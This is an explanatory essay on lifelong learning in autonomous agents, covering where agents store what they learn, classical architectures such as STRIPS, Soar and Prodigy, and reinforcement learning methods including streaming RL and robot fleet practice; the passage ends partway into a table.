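# Lifelong Learning in Autonomous Agents: What Reinforcement Learning and Few-Shot Learning Make Practical

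## What lifelong learning asks of an agent

Lifelong learning, also called continual learning, means lasting improvement from a continuing stream of experience without the loss of earlier abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of agents on professional work, traces the problem to experiments in 1989, which showed that training a neural network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned first. Work in the 1990s added a wider aim, that earlier learning should make later learning easier. According to Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Continual Learning in Transition*, classical researchers assumed that learning happens in a training stage before release, changes the network's internal numbers, and proceeds by small corrections computed from supplied data. These assumptions may not hold for agents that work for weeks in one codebase or one company's records.

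An agent is a system that observes, chooses actions toward a goal and acts, over many steps, with little human direction. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, which may be written by a programmer or produced by training. Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, which then stay fixed during ordinary use. The model receives input only through its context window, a limited stretch of text and other data that holds its instructions, the conversation and the results of its actions so far. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and runs its loop of actions.

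*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour et al., 2026) represents the policy of such an agent as π_θ(· | c), the probabilities of its possible outputs given weights θ and context c. Experience can therefore alter what the model does by changing either θ or c.

Reinforcement learning usually teaches an agent by changing its weights. The agent attempts a task, a scoring rule assigns the attempt a number called the reward, and a training procedure changes the policy so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. Each attempt changes the policy only slightly, so training normally takes many attempts. In-context learning leaves the weights fixed. It is a form of few-shot learning, which means learning a task from a handful of examples or attempts. For example, a capable model can translate a product code if its context window contains three other codes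 with their translations, but it loses that ability when the examples are removed.

### Why each session starts from the same point

A deployed language model normally begins every session in the same state. Its developer fixes the weights after training and serves the same copy to many users. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, describes each request for text as "independent and stateless". A chat appears continuous because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one. Agents also start afresh. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the manual page on memory for the coding agent Claude Code, each session starts with a fresh context window. The agent can't use what it worked out yesterday about a program's layout unless something outside the model saved it and adds it to the new context.

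Developers have reasons to leave an agent's weights unchanged. Updating them is expensive, and as Mirtaheri and colleagues note, an update that helps with one task can harm performance on others. The same weights also serve unrelated customers, so a habit that suits one firm's records could be wrong for another's. Finally, developers test a specific version before release, and the results may not hold after an update.

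### Forty questions about one database

A task in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) makes it easy to see the difference between learning and not learning. An agent has to answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews, which has ten tables covering office products, electronics and musical instruments. The agent gets no description of the tables, and the column names are obscure, such as "prc" for price, "ts" for the time of a review and "vrf" for whether the purchase was verified. The data also contains traps: electronics prices are in whole cents while the other two groups use dollars, electronics has no table of product attributes, and one column of average ratings is out of date and mostly empty.

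The agent may send the database up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers each question. A correct answer earns 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries the agent used, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

In question 8, an agent must count the verified purchases in the electronics data. An agent that doesn't learn has to find out again which tables hold electronics and which column marks a verified purchase, so it needs two or three queries. A learning agent already knows both from earlier work and needs only one. The score is 12/15, or 0.80, with three queries and 14/15, about 0.93, with one. The gain is an agent's score with its accumulated experience minus the same agent's score without it, which here is 0.13.

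After question 20, the designers reorganise the database. They add a second price column with updated prices to electronics and keep the old one. They move the review dates for musical instruments into separate year and month columns and blank out nearly a third of the old entries. They also rename a table of attributes, remove some of its rows and add a new table to replace it. The agent must notice these changes itself.

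Experience can now lower the agent's score. If the agent relies on what it knows and queries the old column for electronics prices, the query runs without an error but returns outdated figures, so the answer is wrong and scores zero. An agent starting afresh would list the columns, see two for price and, if it picked the right one, might score 0.80. That mistake cancels the gains from six questions like question 8. A good learner would respond to the wrong answer by inspecting the tables again. It would discard the facts that had changed and keep those that still held, such as which group of tables belongs to electronics. Researchers use the term "drift" for this kind of change, which makes some past experience out of date.

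### Three conditions

An agent is a lifelong learner to the extent that its updates persist during deployment, it learns useful things efficiently, and it keeps its earlier abilities.

Learning differs from longer reasoning because its effects persist. A model can try several lines of reasoning on a hard question and keep the best, but Hou and colleagues point out that such methods usually leave the system unchanged afterwards. To learn, the system must retain something from the episode that affects its later behaviour. How long it must retain it depends on the job. For a project of several months, a context that lasted until the end would be enough, even if the operator then erased it.

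Efficiency is how little experience an agent needs to learn a lesson. An agent that learns the rule about cents at question 2 can use it for the 18 questions left before the reorganisation, while one that learns it at question 19 can use it for only one. The lesson must also be useful, and a perfect record of every past query may contain very little that helps with the next one.

*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) gives an exact test of whether earlier abilities survive: behaviour that was reliable before an update must still succeed after later updates, given the same inputs and execution conditions. In the database example, an agent that stops using the old price column after the reorganisation has forgotten nothing of value, because the conditions have changed. It would have lost an ability if it could no longer write a correct query after a week of other work.

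Several familiar practices resemble lifelong learning but fall short of it. In one-off fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further on a chosen set of examples and then fixes the weights again, so the model stops learning once it is deployed. Recalling stored facts is not enough either. Memory tests such as LoCoMo use questions about long past conversations, and *Continual Learning Exam* criticizes them for not showing whether the retained knowledge improves the agent's later work. An agent might correctly report that it saw a column of prices in cents last Tuesday and still misstate a price today.

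An agent may improve because its developer releases a better model, even if the new model learned nothing from the old one's work. This can be the hardest kind of improvement for users to tell from learning, since they see an agent that does more than it did last month. But the new model would have done better on question 1 as well, before it had any experience of the database. The distinction is less clear when a developer trains each new version on records of its agent's deployed work. In that case, we need to establish whether experience of the job caused the improvement.

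### Where an agent can store what it learns

*Continual Learning Exam* expresses learning, in slightly simplified notation, as (θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e). An update procedure U takes the agent's current weights θ, everything it retains outside them (s), and a new experience e, and returns θ′ and s′, either of which may be unchanged. The category s is too broad for practical purposes, since a transcript, a notebook and a program differ in how long they last and who can inspect them. The table lists five places where an agent can keep what it learns, with an example of what each might hold from the database job.

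| Place | Example | How long the change lasts | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A trained habit of checking units before reporting a price | Until further training alters it | No; it consists of shifts in a great many numbers |
| Context | The earlier queries and their results | Until the session ends or the text leaves the window | Usually, as text |
| Memory store | A note that electronics prices are in cents | Until the agent or a person edits or deletes it | Yes, if it is plain text; no, if it is in numerical form |
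| Harness | A step that lists all columns at the start of each session | Until the next edit | Yes, as instructions and code |
| Tools | A saved script that returns any price in dollars | Until someone replaces or removes it | Yes, as code |

Authors draw these boundaries differently. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) defines the harness as "everything wrapped around the model", including memory and skill libraries. Separating a memory store from the harness is still useful in practice because they constrain the agent to different degrees. Anthropic warns that Claude Code treats saved notes as context and may not follow them strictly. To block an action regardless of the model's output, a user has to put a check in the harness, where it runs as an ordinary program.

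A note can also last indefinitely without affecting what the agent does. When a session starts, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its own memory index, whichever comes first. It opens its more detailed files when it needs them, so a lesson in one of those files has no effect in a session where the agent doesn't look it up.

Context also cannot always be inspected. When a session outgrows the context window, the harness can use compaction, which replaces the long context with a shorter summary so that work can continue. Instructions that a user gave only in conversation may be lost in the process, whereas Claude Code rereads the project's main instruction file from disk. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes a version in which the shortened context includes an encrypted item that is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so a supervisor could not read it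 to learn what the agent had carried forward.

Hou and colleagues see a regular trade-off across three of these places. From weights to external memory to context, information becomes easier to store and easier for a person to understand, but recall becomes less stable and capacity shrinks. Knowledge in the weights takes up none of the context window. Material in context is available immediately, but old and new material must share a limited space, and the model's attention is spread more thinly as the text grows. No single place is best for everything an agent might learn in the database job. A column name that may change next month belongs in a note, where the agent can delete it. A general habit of distrusting unfamiliar units might be worth training into the weights.

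### What would make it practical

An agent could meet all three conditions in a laboratory and still be a poor choice for an employer. Whether lifelong learning is practical depends on four criteria: how much the agent improves per unit of experience, how well it retains what it has learned, how much the learning costs, and how sure we can be that the agent is still safe after it changes.

Gain is a better measure than the raw score because a strong model can score well without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues calculate gain by running the same system on the same questions with and without its history and subtracting one score from the other, so the questions' difficulty for that system affects both scores equally. How much experience an agent needs matters as much as its total gain. An agent that needs thirty questions to reach a level another reaches in five may be worthless in a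 job where the database changes every twenty questions.

Retention has to be measured repeatedly. The obvious method is to keep a set of tasks that the agent once did reliably and rerun them after each update. The set includes tasks unrelated to the agent's current work, because nobody can know beforehand which ability an update will damage.

The cost of lifelong learning includes labour as well as computing. Training is expensive at the time of the update. Experience held in context needs no training, but the model must process it again, at further expense, each time the agent uses it. In trials by Asawa and colleagues, the average price of a run ranged from $7.60 to $62.80 across systems. People also have to grade results, correct mistakes and tidy up. Anthropic, for example, advises users to periodically remove outdated or conflicting rules from their instruction files. An agent is not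 practical if it saves an analyst ten minutes a day but needs fifteen minutes of this work.

A learning agent is hard to assure because approval normally covers a fixed version, and the agent soon changes. What it learns may be unsafe as well as unhelpful. One answer is to check each change before the agent uses it. In *Harness Continual Learning*, a proposed change stays separate from the working harness until an evaluator has tested whether it is valid, improves current performance and preserves earlier behaviour. A person can also read a change to text or code before accepting it. Changes to the weights cannot be read this way, so the operator has to judge them by testing how the agent now behaves.

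## Why early agent architectures found learning hard to include

Researchers have tried to build learning into complete agents since the early 1970s. Programmers wrote separate modules for these agents, perhaps one for vision, one for planning and one for carrying out plans, and an agent architecture was the design that connected them. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) explains that an architecture is hard to design because the agent needs both enough built-in structure to behave coherently and enough flexibility to adapt, through learning, to its task and surroundings. The agent can't learn anything the designer has fixed, but if the designer leaves a part open to learning, that part can change in ways the other modules weren't built to handle.

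### Reusable plans for a robot

Shakey was a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute with a television camera, touch sensors and a bar for pushing boxes. It worked in an area of seven rooms and eight doors. Its planning program, STRIPS, held about 160 logical statements about this area, such as which room each box was in. STRIPS described each action by the statements that had to be true beforehand, those the action made false and those it made true. To plan, it looked for an action that would make an unmet goal statement true, then for actions that would make that action possible, and so on.

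At first, STRIPS solved every problem from scratch. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) added a way to keep the solutions. After finding a plan, the system replaced particular boxes, doors and rooms with variables. A plan to push box 2 against box 1 and leave by a certain door became a plan to push any box against any other and leave by any suitable door. The system stored this general plan in a table showing which steps supplied the conditions for later ones, so the planner could also extract part of a plan. In one example, the planner needed only two of the effects of a seven-step plan, so it cut the plan to three steps.

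Fikes and colleagues gave STRIPS five problems in a row, with and without its stored plans. The stored plans cut the time for the second problem from 9 minutes 42 seconds to 3 minutes 54 seconds. The fourth, which required pushing three boxes together, fell from over 14 minutes to under 5. The third hardly improved, from 7:03 to 6:34. STRIPS could not solve the fifth problem without stored plans, but with them it produced an eleven-step plan in about nine minutes. By the standard of gain set out earlier, the agent had learned from experience, and it needed only one example of each kind of plan.

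The stored plans also helped the robot when something went wrong. In one run, the robot was crossing one room to reach another when it found a box blocking the door. Because the plan used variables instead of fixed names, the program supervising its execution could substitute a different door, and the robot went around through another room.

The system built by Fikes and colleagues deleted a stored plan when a newer one contained it, which left only two of the five. But they warned that any system that learns plans must also forget some, or risk "being swamped by an ever-increasing repertoire". They suggested discarding seldom-used plans but had not tried it.

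### How Soar turns a solved problem into a rule

Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, was more ambitious. Its creators wanted one architecture for many kinds of task, with learning built into its basic operation. Soar's long-term knowledge consists of if-then rules, and a working memory holds facts about the current situation. On each cycle, every rule whose conditions match the working memory fires and adds to it a new fact or a preference for one option over another. When no more rules can fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to choose an option.

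When the preferences are missing or contradict one another, Soar reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, explain how Soar learns from these episodes by a process called chunking. Suppose a delivery robot running Soar is carrying a parcel and must choose between two doors.

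1. No rule favours either door, so the robot reaches an impasse, and Soar creates a subgoal to choose one.
2. Rules fire within the subgoal, and Soar records what each one read and produced. One rule reads the battery level and the distance, and concludes that the charge will last. Another reads that the parcel is for the laboratory and that the left door leads there, and concludes that the left door is on the route. A third reads that this door is open and wider than the parcel, and concludes that the parcel will fit through. A final rule combines the conclusions about route and fit into a preference for the left door.
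3. Soar traces this preference backwards through the records until it reaches facts that existed before the impasse. It finds four: the parcel's destination, where the door leads, that the door is open, and that it is wide enough. The battery does not appear, because the final preference did not depend on it.
4. Soar replaces the particular parcel, door and room with variables and stores a new rule, or chunk: prefer an open door that leads to the parcel's destination and is wide enough for the parcel.
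5. The next time the robot faces a similar choice, the chunk fires at once, and no impasse occurs.

The robot learns the lesson from one episode, can use it immediately, and retains it. In this basic form, though, chunking saves the robot from repeating its reasoning but adds nothing that its existing rules and facts did not already imply. An agent that learned only this way could get faster at the database job described earlier, but it would discover that electronics prices are in cents only if it already had rules for working that out from the data.

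Chunking also could not delete, modify or replace existing rules. It could only add new ones, and Soar could not examine its own rules, which it stored as compiled code. If a rule used in the subgoal was wrong, the chunk would contain the same error, and the agent could at best learn another rule to override it. Soar's developers later added other kinds of learning and memory, including reinforcement learning and a store of past episodes.

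### When learning makes an agent slower

Prodigy, a planning system built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, learned in a similar way. *Explanation-based learning* contrasts this method with that of most learning programs, which compare many examples and extract what they have in common. An explanation-based learner uses what it already knows to explain why a single example belongs to a category, then turns the explanation into a rule for recognising further cases. For instance, Prodigy might explain why a choice had led to a dead end and store a rule for avoiding such choices.

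A rule like this can be correct and still harm the agent. The planner has to check whether the rule applies every time it might be relevant, and most of those checks find nothing. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, concluded that the total benefit of applying such knowledge must exceed the total cost of testing for it. Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, had Prodigy estimate both sides. The value of a rule is

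utility = (average saving × frequency of use) − average matching cost

Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds whenever it applies, it applies to 2% of problems, and checking it takes 10 milliseconds on every problem. The rule saves an average of 200 × 0.02, or 4 milliseconds per problem, but the check takes 10, so the agent loses 6 milliseconds per problem. The rule would break even if it applied to 5% of problems, or if the check took only 4 milliseconds.

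Researchers called this the utility problem. Prodigy estimated the three quantities from its training problems and discarded rules that took more time to check than they saved. The estimates are reliable only if later problems resemble the training problems, so a change in the work can make a once-useful rule slow the system down. They also depend on the other rules. If a new rule catches the same dead ends earlier, the old one still takes 10 milliseconds to check but no longer saves any time.

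*Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* examined why explanation-based learning sped up planning in some domains but not others. It traced the successes to cases where Prodigy could explain its own behaviour without recursion, that is, without an explanation that contains another of the same form. The theory also predicted that STATIC, a program that analysed a domain's description in advance, could sometimes match Prodigy's performance, which meant that the planner did not need experience in those cases.

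Soar had a more extreme version of the utility problem. Tambe and colleagues ran Soar on eight tasks before and after chunking, and measured how many actions its rules performed and how long it spent matching rules against its working memory. A speedup below 1 in the table means Soar became slower.

| Task | Reduction in actions | Overall speedup in matching | Chunks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 11.59 times | 10.27 | 10 |
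| Water jug | 9.13 times | 5.22 | 11 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.20 times | 5.16 | 4 |
| Farmer | 11.09 times | 5.04 | 14 |
| Eight-puzzle | 6.53 times | 0.99 | 11 |
| Grid | 13.54 times | 0.85 | 14 |
| 2-Queens | 5.21 times | 0.32 | 3 |
| Magic square | 6.59 times | 0.25 | 5 |

In the magic-square task, Soar needed less than a sixth as many actions after learning five rules, but matching took four times as long overall because each action had become about 25 times slower. The number of rules could not explain the slowdown, since Soar learned twice as many rules in the syllogism task and ran it ten times faster afterward.

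The cause was the work needed to check a single rule. Consider a rule whose conditions describe a path: the robot is at point x, x connects to y, y connects to z, and so on. If every point connects to three others, the matching program has three partial matches to follow after one link, nine after two and 729 after six. It may have to follow them all before determining whether the rule applies. In general, b connections per point and n links give bⁿ partial matches. Soar couldn't use its knowledge to shorten this search, because matching was a fixed process beneath the level at which the agent reasoned.

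Tambe and colleagues responded by restricting the language in which Soar's rules and facts were written, so that the computation needed to check a rule could grow at most linearly with its length. This made some tasks more cumbersome for programmers to describe. The restriction guaranteed that every chunk would take little computation to check, but not that it would be useful. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* later pointed out that earlier heuristic remedies, including Minton's, could not guarantee that using a learned rule would take less computation than the problem solving it replaced.

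Learning did not usually slow Soar down. Tambe and colleagues found only the four bad cases among several dozen tasks in the project's history. In the early 1990s, Robert Doorenbos and colleagues ran a Soar system through 6,550 problems to study how matching time changed as rules accumulated, and Doorenbos later developed faster matching methods for very large sets of learned rules. But such an agent was difficult to deploy because its designers couldn't say in advance which tasks would go badly.

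### Agents that did without learning

Belief-desire-intention agents, another influential design, mostly left learning out. They draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1980s account of human planning, which Anand Rao, Michael Georgeff and others turned into working software. The agent's beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are the outcomes it might pursue, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. When something happens, the agent updates its beliefs, looks in a library for plans that suit the situation, commits to one and carries it out. If the plan fails, it can try another.

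In the standard design, programmers wrote the plan library and the agent never added to it. An engineer could therefore read every plan before the system went into service, and the agent's commitment to its current plan kept it from changing course at each new observation. But a plan that failed repeatedly would stay in the library unchanged.

Early research on groups of agents also put other problems ahead of learning. *Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025), which presents the views of a panel of 24 researchers, traces the multi-agent field partly to robotics researchers of the late 1980s and early 1990s, who had begun to ask how to combine planning, reasoning, learning and vision in one agent. The field then turned towards cooperation, negotiation and game theory. Learning was part of it from the start but "was not the centre of attention" for roughly the first decade. Multi-agent reinforcement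 learning later became the field's largest area, and the panel suggests this may be because its experiments are quick to set up and need no expensive hardware. The panel still found it short of applications and of a clear direction.

Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell made learning central to their work on lifelong robot learning in the mid-1990s. Most robot-learning research at the time studied one task in isolation, and learning each task from scratch took more trials than a physical robot could reasonably perform. Thrun and Mitchell proposed that a robot should reuse knowledge common to its tasks, such as how its sensors behave and what its movements do. In one of their methods, neural networks first learn to predict the effects of the robot's actions. The robot then uses those predictions to explain each attempt at a new task, much as Prodigy explained its successes and failures, and so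 learns more from each attempt.

Prodigy's explanations relied on knowledge that a programmer had supplied and the system assumed was correct. Thrun and Mitchell's method relied on a network's predictions, which could be wrong, so it gave an explanation less weight when those predictions had fitted the observations poorly. They tested it on a small mobile robot that learned to navigate indoors and to find and fetch an object. The tasks were modest, but what the robot learned first made the next task easier.

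### What a single network removes

Four obstacles recur in this history, and a single large neural network affects each of them differently.

An agent with several modules has to work out which one deserves the credit or blame for a result. Fikes and colleagues described this problem for the robot Shakey. If an action consistently fails to have the effect the planner expects, the description of the action may be wrong, the action may work only under conditions that the description omits, or the routine that drives the motors may need repair. They had no algorithm for choosing among these explanations. In a single network, training can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and adjust all the weights together. This divides the blame among the weights, but not among actions taken at different times. If an agent takes forty actions and fails, it can't tell from one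 low score at the end which action was the mistake.

One module may also be unable to use what another has learned. Soar could run its chunks but not read them. Fikes and colleagues feared that a long stored plan might have so many preconditions that the program that checked them would be unlikely to succeed. Good design could solve this in particular cases. Shakey's planner and the program supervising its actions shared the same stored plans. *Integrating abstraction and explanation-based learning in PRODIGY* (1991) combined a module that simplified problems with one that learned search rules, and the pair improved performance more than either alone. But researchers had to engineer each such connection. A large network removes most of this work because the same weights help interpret a request, plan and write out an action, so all three can use a change made in training.

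Stored knowledge slowed Soar and Prodigy because they had to search it. Training a neural network further normally changes the values of its weights but not their number, so producing each word takes as much computation as before. In this respect, storing knowledge in the weights avoids the utility problem. The problem returns when an agent keeps notes or procedures in a memory store, because it must again search for the relevant ones and spend time reading some that turn out to be useless.

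The remaining obstacle is that changing one module can disrupt others that depend on it. If an engineer adjusted Shakey's pushing routine so that boxes stopped short of the wall, every stored plan that relied on the old behaviour would become unreliable. Training a network as a whole lets its parts adjust to each other, but because those parts share weights, learning something new can make the network forget what it learned earlier.

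Most current agents consist of a network with modules around it. The harness, tools and memory store can all change separately from the model, and a procedure that suited one version of the model may cause the next to make mistakes. In late 2024, the AAAI panel observed that researchers were again borrowing from the classical architectures, but found it unclear how much the new work on agents drew on earlier work.

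## Reinforcement learning from continuing experience

An RL agent needs far less built-in knowledge than Soar or Prodigy did and can start without a description of how its world works, but it usually needs many more attempts to learn. The oldest RL methods also suit an agent with an open-ended job, because they update the agent after every action and don't need to store past experience.

### How one step changes the agent

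Many RL methods estimate the value of each situation, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton described in 1988, corrects that estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the agent's previous situation, s′ is its current one, and r is the reward it received in between. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The part in brackets, the temporal-difference error, is the gap between the old estimate and a new one that includes the latest step.

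Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel. It moves from a corridor, whose value it estimates at 0.50, to the laboratory door, whose value it estimates at 0.80. The move earns no reward. With a discount factor γ = 0.9 and a learning rate α = 0.1, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.22, so the corridor's value rises by a tenth of that, to 0.522. The robot has learned from this step without waiting to see whether the delivery succeeds. If the robot keeps finding the door locked, the door's value falls, and after enough trips the corridor's value falls too.

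This gradual backward spread of values is one way for an agent that fails after forty actions to work out which was the mistake, a problem called credit assignment. It can be slow, since a failure may take many attempts to affect the value of the first action. Eligibility traces speed this up by keeping a fading record of the situations the agent has recently passed through and applying each error to all of them, with less weight for older ones. If the record fades by a factor of 0.72 per step, the error of 0.22 adds 0.022 to the value of the corridor, about 0.016 to the situation before it and 0.011 to the one before that. The weight depends on how recent a situation is, whether or not it mattered, so the agent still needs repeated experience to find the real cause.

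Values can guide behaviour in two ways. In Q-learning, the agent estimates a value for every action in each situation and usually takes the highest-valued action. In actor-critic methods, it learns a separate policy, making an action more likely if the error that followed was positive and less likely if it was negative.

An agent that always took the action it valued most might never find out that another corridor was quicker. It has to explore, most simply by taking a random action on a small fraction of steps. In training, programmers often reduce this fraction over a planned number of steps, but an agent that works indefinitely has no such end point. If it stops exploring, it won't notice when a blocked corridor reopens, but continuing to explore will send some of its deliveries the wrong way.

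### Assumptions that fail in a working life

Standard RL theory models the world as a Markov decision process, which has a set of situations, fixed probabilities for where each action leads, and a fixed rule for rewards. Such a world has a best policy, and an agent that has found it can stop learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the resulting practice "train-then-fix". TD-Gammon taught itself backgammon in the 1990s and then competed with a frozen policy, and AlphaGo's developers froze its policy before it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Freezing the policies did little harm because the rules of these games never change.

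Games also restart from the same position, and a simulator can start an agent anywhere. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that RL often stalls on difficult handling tasks when training keeps revisiting the same few situations. Starting from a wide range of simulated positions allowed one algorithm to solve many such tasks. A robot in a real kitchen can't be reset this way after it drops a cup.

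The world outside a simulator also changes. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) classified continual RL problems by the scope of the change and what drives it. Behdin and colleagues describe four sources of change after an agent's release. The agent's own actions may alter its surroundings. For example, when the ride company Lyft sends a driver across town, it changes which cars are free for the next customer. Outside conditions also shift with the seasons or as a machine wears. The operator may want something different. Eventually, the agent also meets a situation that its training never covered.

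A game's rules define its score, but when an agent does a real job, somebody has to measure success. A factory can install sensors that measure how well a cleaning robot does on every run, but feedback in a home is sporadic, and a failing sensor may give misleading readings. Behdin and colleagues therefore argue for continued learning only in jobs where a reliable reward is still available after release.

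Mistakes use few resources in simulation but can use far more elsewhere, and a rule for choosing what to practise may not account for this. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) describes a scheduler that kept making a robot retry, and would have continued indefinitely, although each retry took 48 seconds and a full movement of the arm.

### When the best agent never settles

Standard RL also assumes that training ends. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) drop this assumption in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* and define a continual RL problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning.

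A formal definition of continual reinforcement learning starts from a set of behaviours called a basis. For a neural network, the basis could contain one behaviour for every possible setting of its weights. A learning rule picks a member of the basis after each new experience. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it acts exactly like a single member of the basis. A problem is continual if every agent that achieves the best available performance keeps switching between members.

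Abel and colleagues illustrated this with agents moving around a grid to collect rewards. The grid had ten versions with different walls and rewards, and at each step the version had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing without notice. Two Q-learning agents explored at the same rate, 15%. One kept its step size α at 0.1, while the other gradually reduced it to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent with the constant step size earned more on average because, under the update rule, errors can't change an estimate once α is zero.

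Whether a problem counts as continual depends on the basis. For example, a robot might need one gait on dry floors and another on wet ones. The best agent must keep switching between gaits if the basis contains only single gaits, but if it also contains the behaviour "check the floor, then choose a gait", the agent can adopt that behaviour and keep it. Abel and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that in practice available computing power and network design narrow the choice. The ambiguity also affects in-context learning. Behdin and colleagues accept that in-context learning could in principle count as continual learning, but consider it an open question whether a finite context window can support credit assignment and exploration.

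The definition also requires less than lifelong learning does, because an agent could satisfy it by relearning each grid from scratch after every switch, without retaining anything.

Behdin and colleagues count regular retraining of a frozen policy as a form of continued learning, but point out that performance declines between rounds and that people usually decide when to begin the next one. The size of the decline depends on how fast the job changes. At Lyft, the supply of drivers changes with every match. In 2021, after a test that alternated between policies in service, the company introduced a matching system that updates its value estimates from live results. The system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. That figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much Lyft would have lost by freezing the estimates after a few months.

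### Learning from each observation once

Temporal-difference learning can use each observation once and then discard it, which researchers call streaming learning. This works well when the agent keeps its values in a table, because changing one entry doesn't affect the others. In a deep neural network, changing the weights to correct one estimate can disturb many others. Consecutive observations also tend to look alike, so a run of similar updates can pull the whole network in one direction. From the 2010s, most developers avoided these problems by storing past steps, sometimes a million of them, in a replay buffer and training on batches drawn from it.

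Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024), in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, measured how much standard methods depend on stored experience. They cut the buffers of three widely used algorithms to a single step and tested them on 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks. Typical performance was close to a random policy's, even with the best of 30 settings chosen for each task. The algorithms also did poorly with small and moderate buffers.

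Stream-X makes each update safe enough to apply immediately. It rescales observations and rewards using running averages, so that a game with scores in the thousands doesn't produce updates thousands of times larger than a game with scores of 1. It also standardises the signals inside each layer of the network and begins training with few connections between units, so that early updates interfere less with one another.

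The remaining change limits how far any weight can move. Suppose a weight usually receives corrections of about 0.5, and one surprising observation produces a correction of 50. An ordinary update would move the weight 100 times as far as usual. Stream-X divides each correction u by v, a slowly fading record of the largest recent one:

v ← max(βv, |u|), then w ← w + αu/v

Here w is the weight, and β, just below 1, sets how slowly the record fades. (The full version adds a tiny constant to v to avoid division by zero.) Since v is never smaller than the current correction, the weight cannot move by more than α. The drawback is that after the surprise, ordinary corrections move the weight only about a hundredth as far until the record fades.

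Stream-X algorithms, each using one set of settings for all tasks, often matched methods that use a buffer. Elsayed and colleagues then tested Stream-X under drift, using a simulated four-legged robot on a floor that alternated between high grip and almost none every 2 million steps. The streaming agent recovered after each change, and on all eight returns to a floor it had met before, it did at least as well as on the previous visit. SAC, a standard algorithm with a buffer of a million steps, collapsed at the first change and never recovered. Just after the change, most of its stored experience came from the previous floor, but it still performed poorly after the buffer had refilled, so stale data can't be the whole explanation. The experiment doesn't establish whether the streaming agent remembered the slippery floor or quickly relearned it.

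Elsayed and colleagues also ran their method for 11 hours on a physical four-legged robot in a laboratory where people came and went and daylight faded. The robot earned reward for facing a set direction, which it measured with a magnetometer, and an automatic reset moved it to a random position every two minutes. It was still consistently off target after six hours, but the error had almost gone by ten hours. Another version, running on a circuit board 4.5 centimetres long, learned the video game Pong from the screen image, and its win rate rose from about 45% to 97% over 500,000 steps.

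In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) tried to learn more from each observation by adding a second training signal, based on the network's predictions of its own internal representations. The method beat earlier streaming methods on Atari and two other groups of games, and needed only a few ordinary processor cores. According to *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026), streaming methods have taught robots to reach with an arm and to navigate from scratch, but four-legged walking and handling objects remain harder and less efficient to learn this way.

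### Robots that practise real tasks

Robots rarely learn useful manipulation tasks from scratch. Most recent studies begin with a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Developers first train it to imitate human demonstrations. RL then starts from a reasonable policy and needs much less exploration to improve it.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained a model of this kind at the robotics company Physical Intelligence to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Their method works in rounds:

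1. The robots attempt the task. People reset the scene and label each attempt a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain before success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. The predictions show whether each action left the robot better or worse off than expected. The system labels the action "positive" or "negative" accordingly, and always labels human corrections "positive".
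4. The policy trains on all the attempts, including the failures, with these labels as part of its input. At work it receives the "positive" label, so it produces the kind of action that went with better results.

Practice more than doubled successes per hour for espresso and for a varied set of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. One policy made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. It didn't learn during that run, because the method updates the policy only between rounds. Amin and colleagues restarted each round from the original pretrained model and trained it on all the data collected so far, which they found helped avoid policy drift. Experience accumulated in the dataset, and each round produced a new policy specialized for one task.

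In *Learning While Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) shortened this cycle. Sixteen robots shared one policy for eight tasks, from restocking shelves to brewing tea, and sent data from their attempts to a central computer. The computer trained the policy on a mixture of old and new data and sent the robots an updated version every 50 training steps. During practice, the system changed only the part of the policy that generates movements and left the part that handles vision and language fixed.

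*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used a simpler method with up to 96 robots, training a shared policy to imitate the robots' own successes. When a robot fails, the system takes up to three seconds from just before the failure and searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trains the policy more often on what the successful robots did in those moments.

| Study and task | Practice | What people supplied | Change |
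|---|---|---|---|
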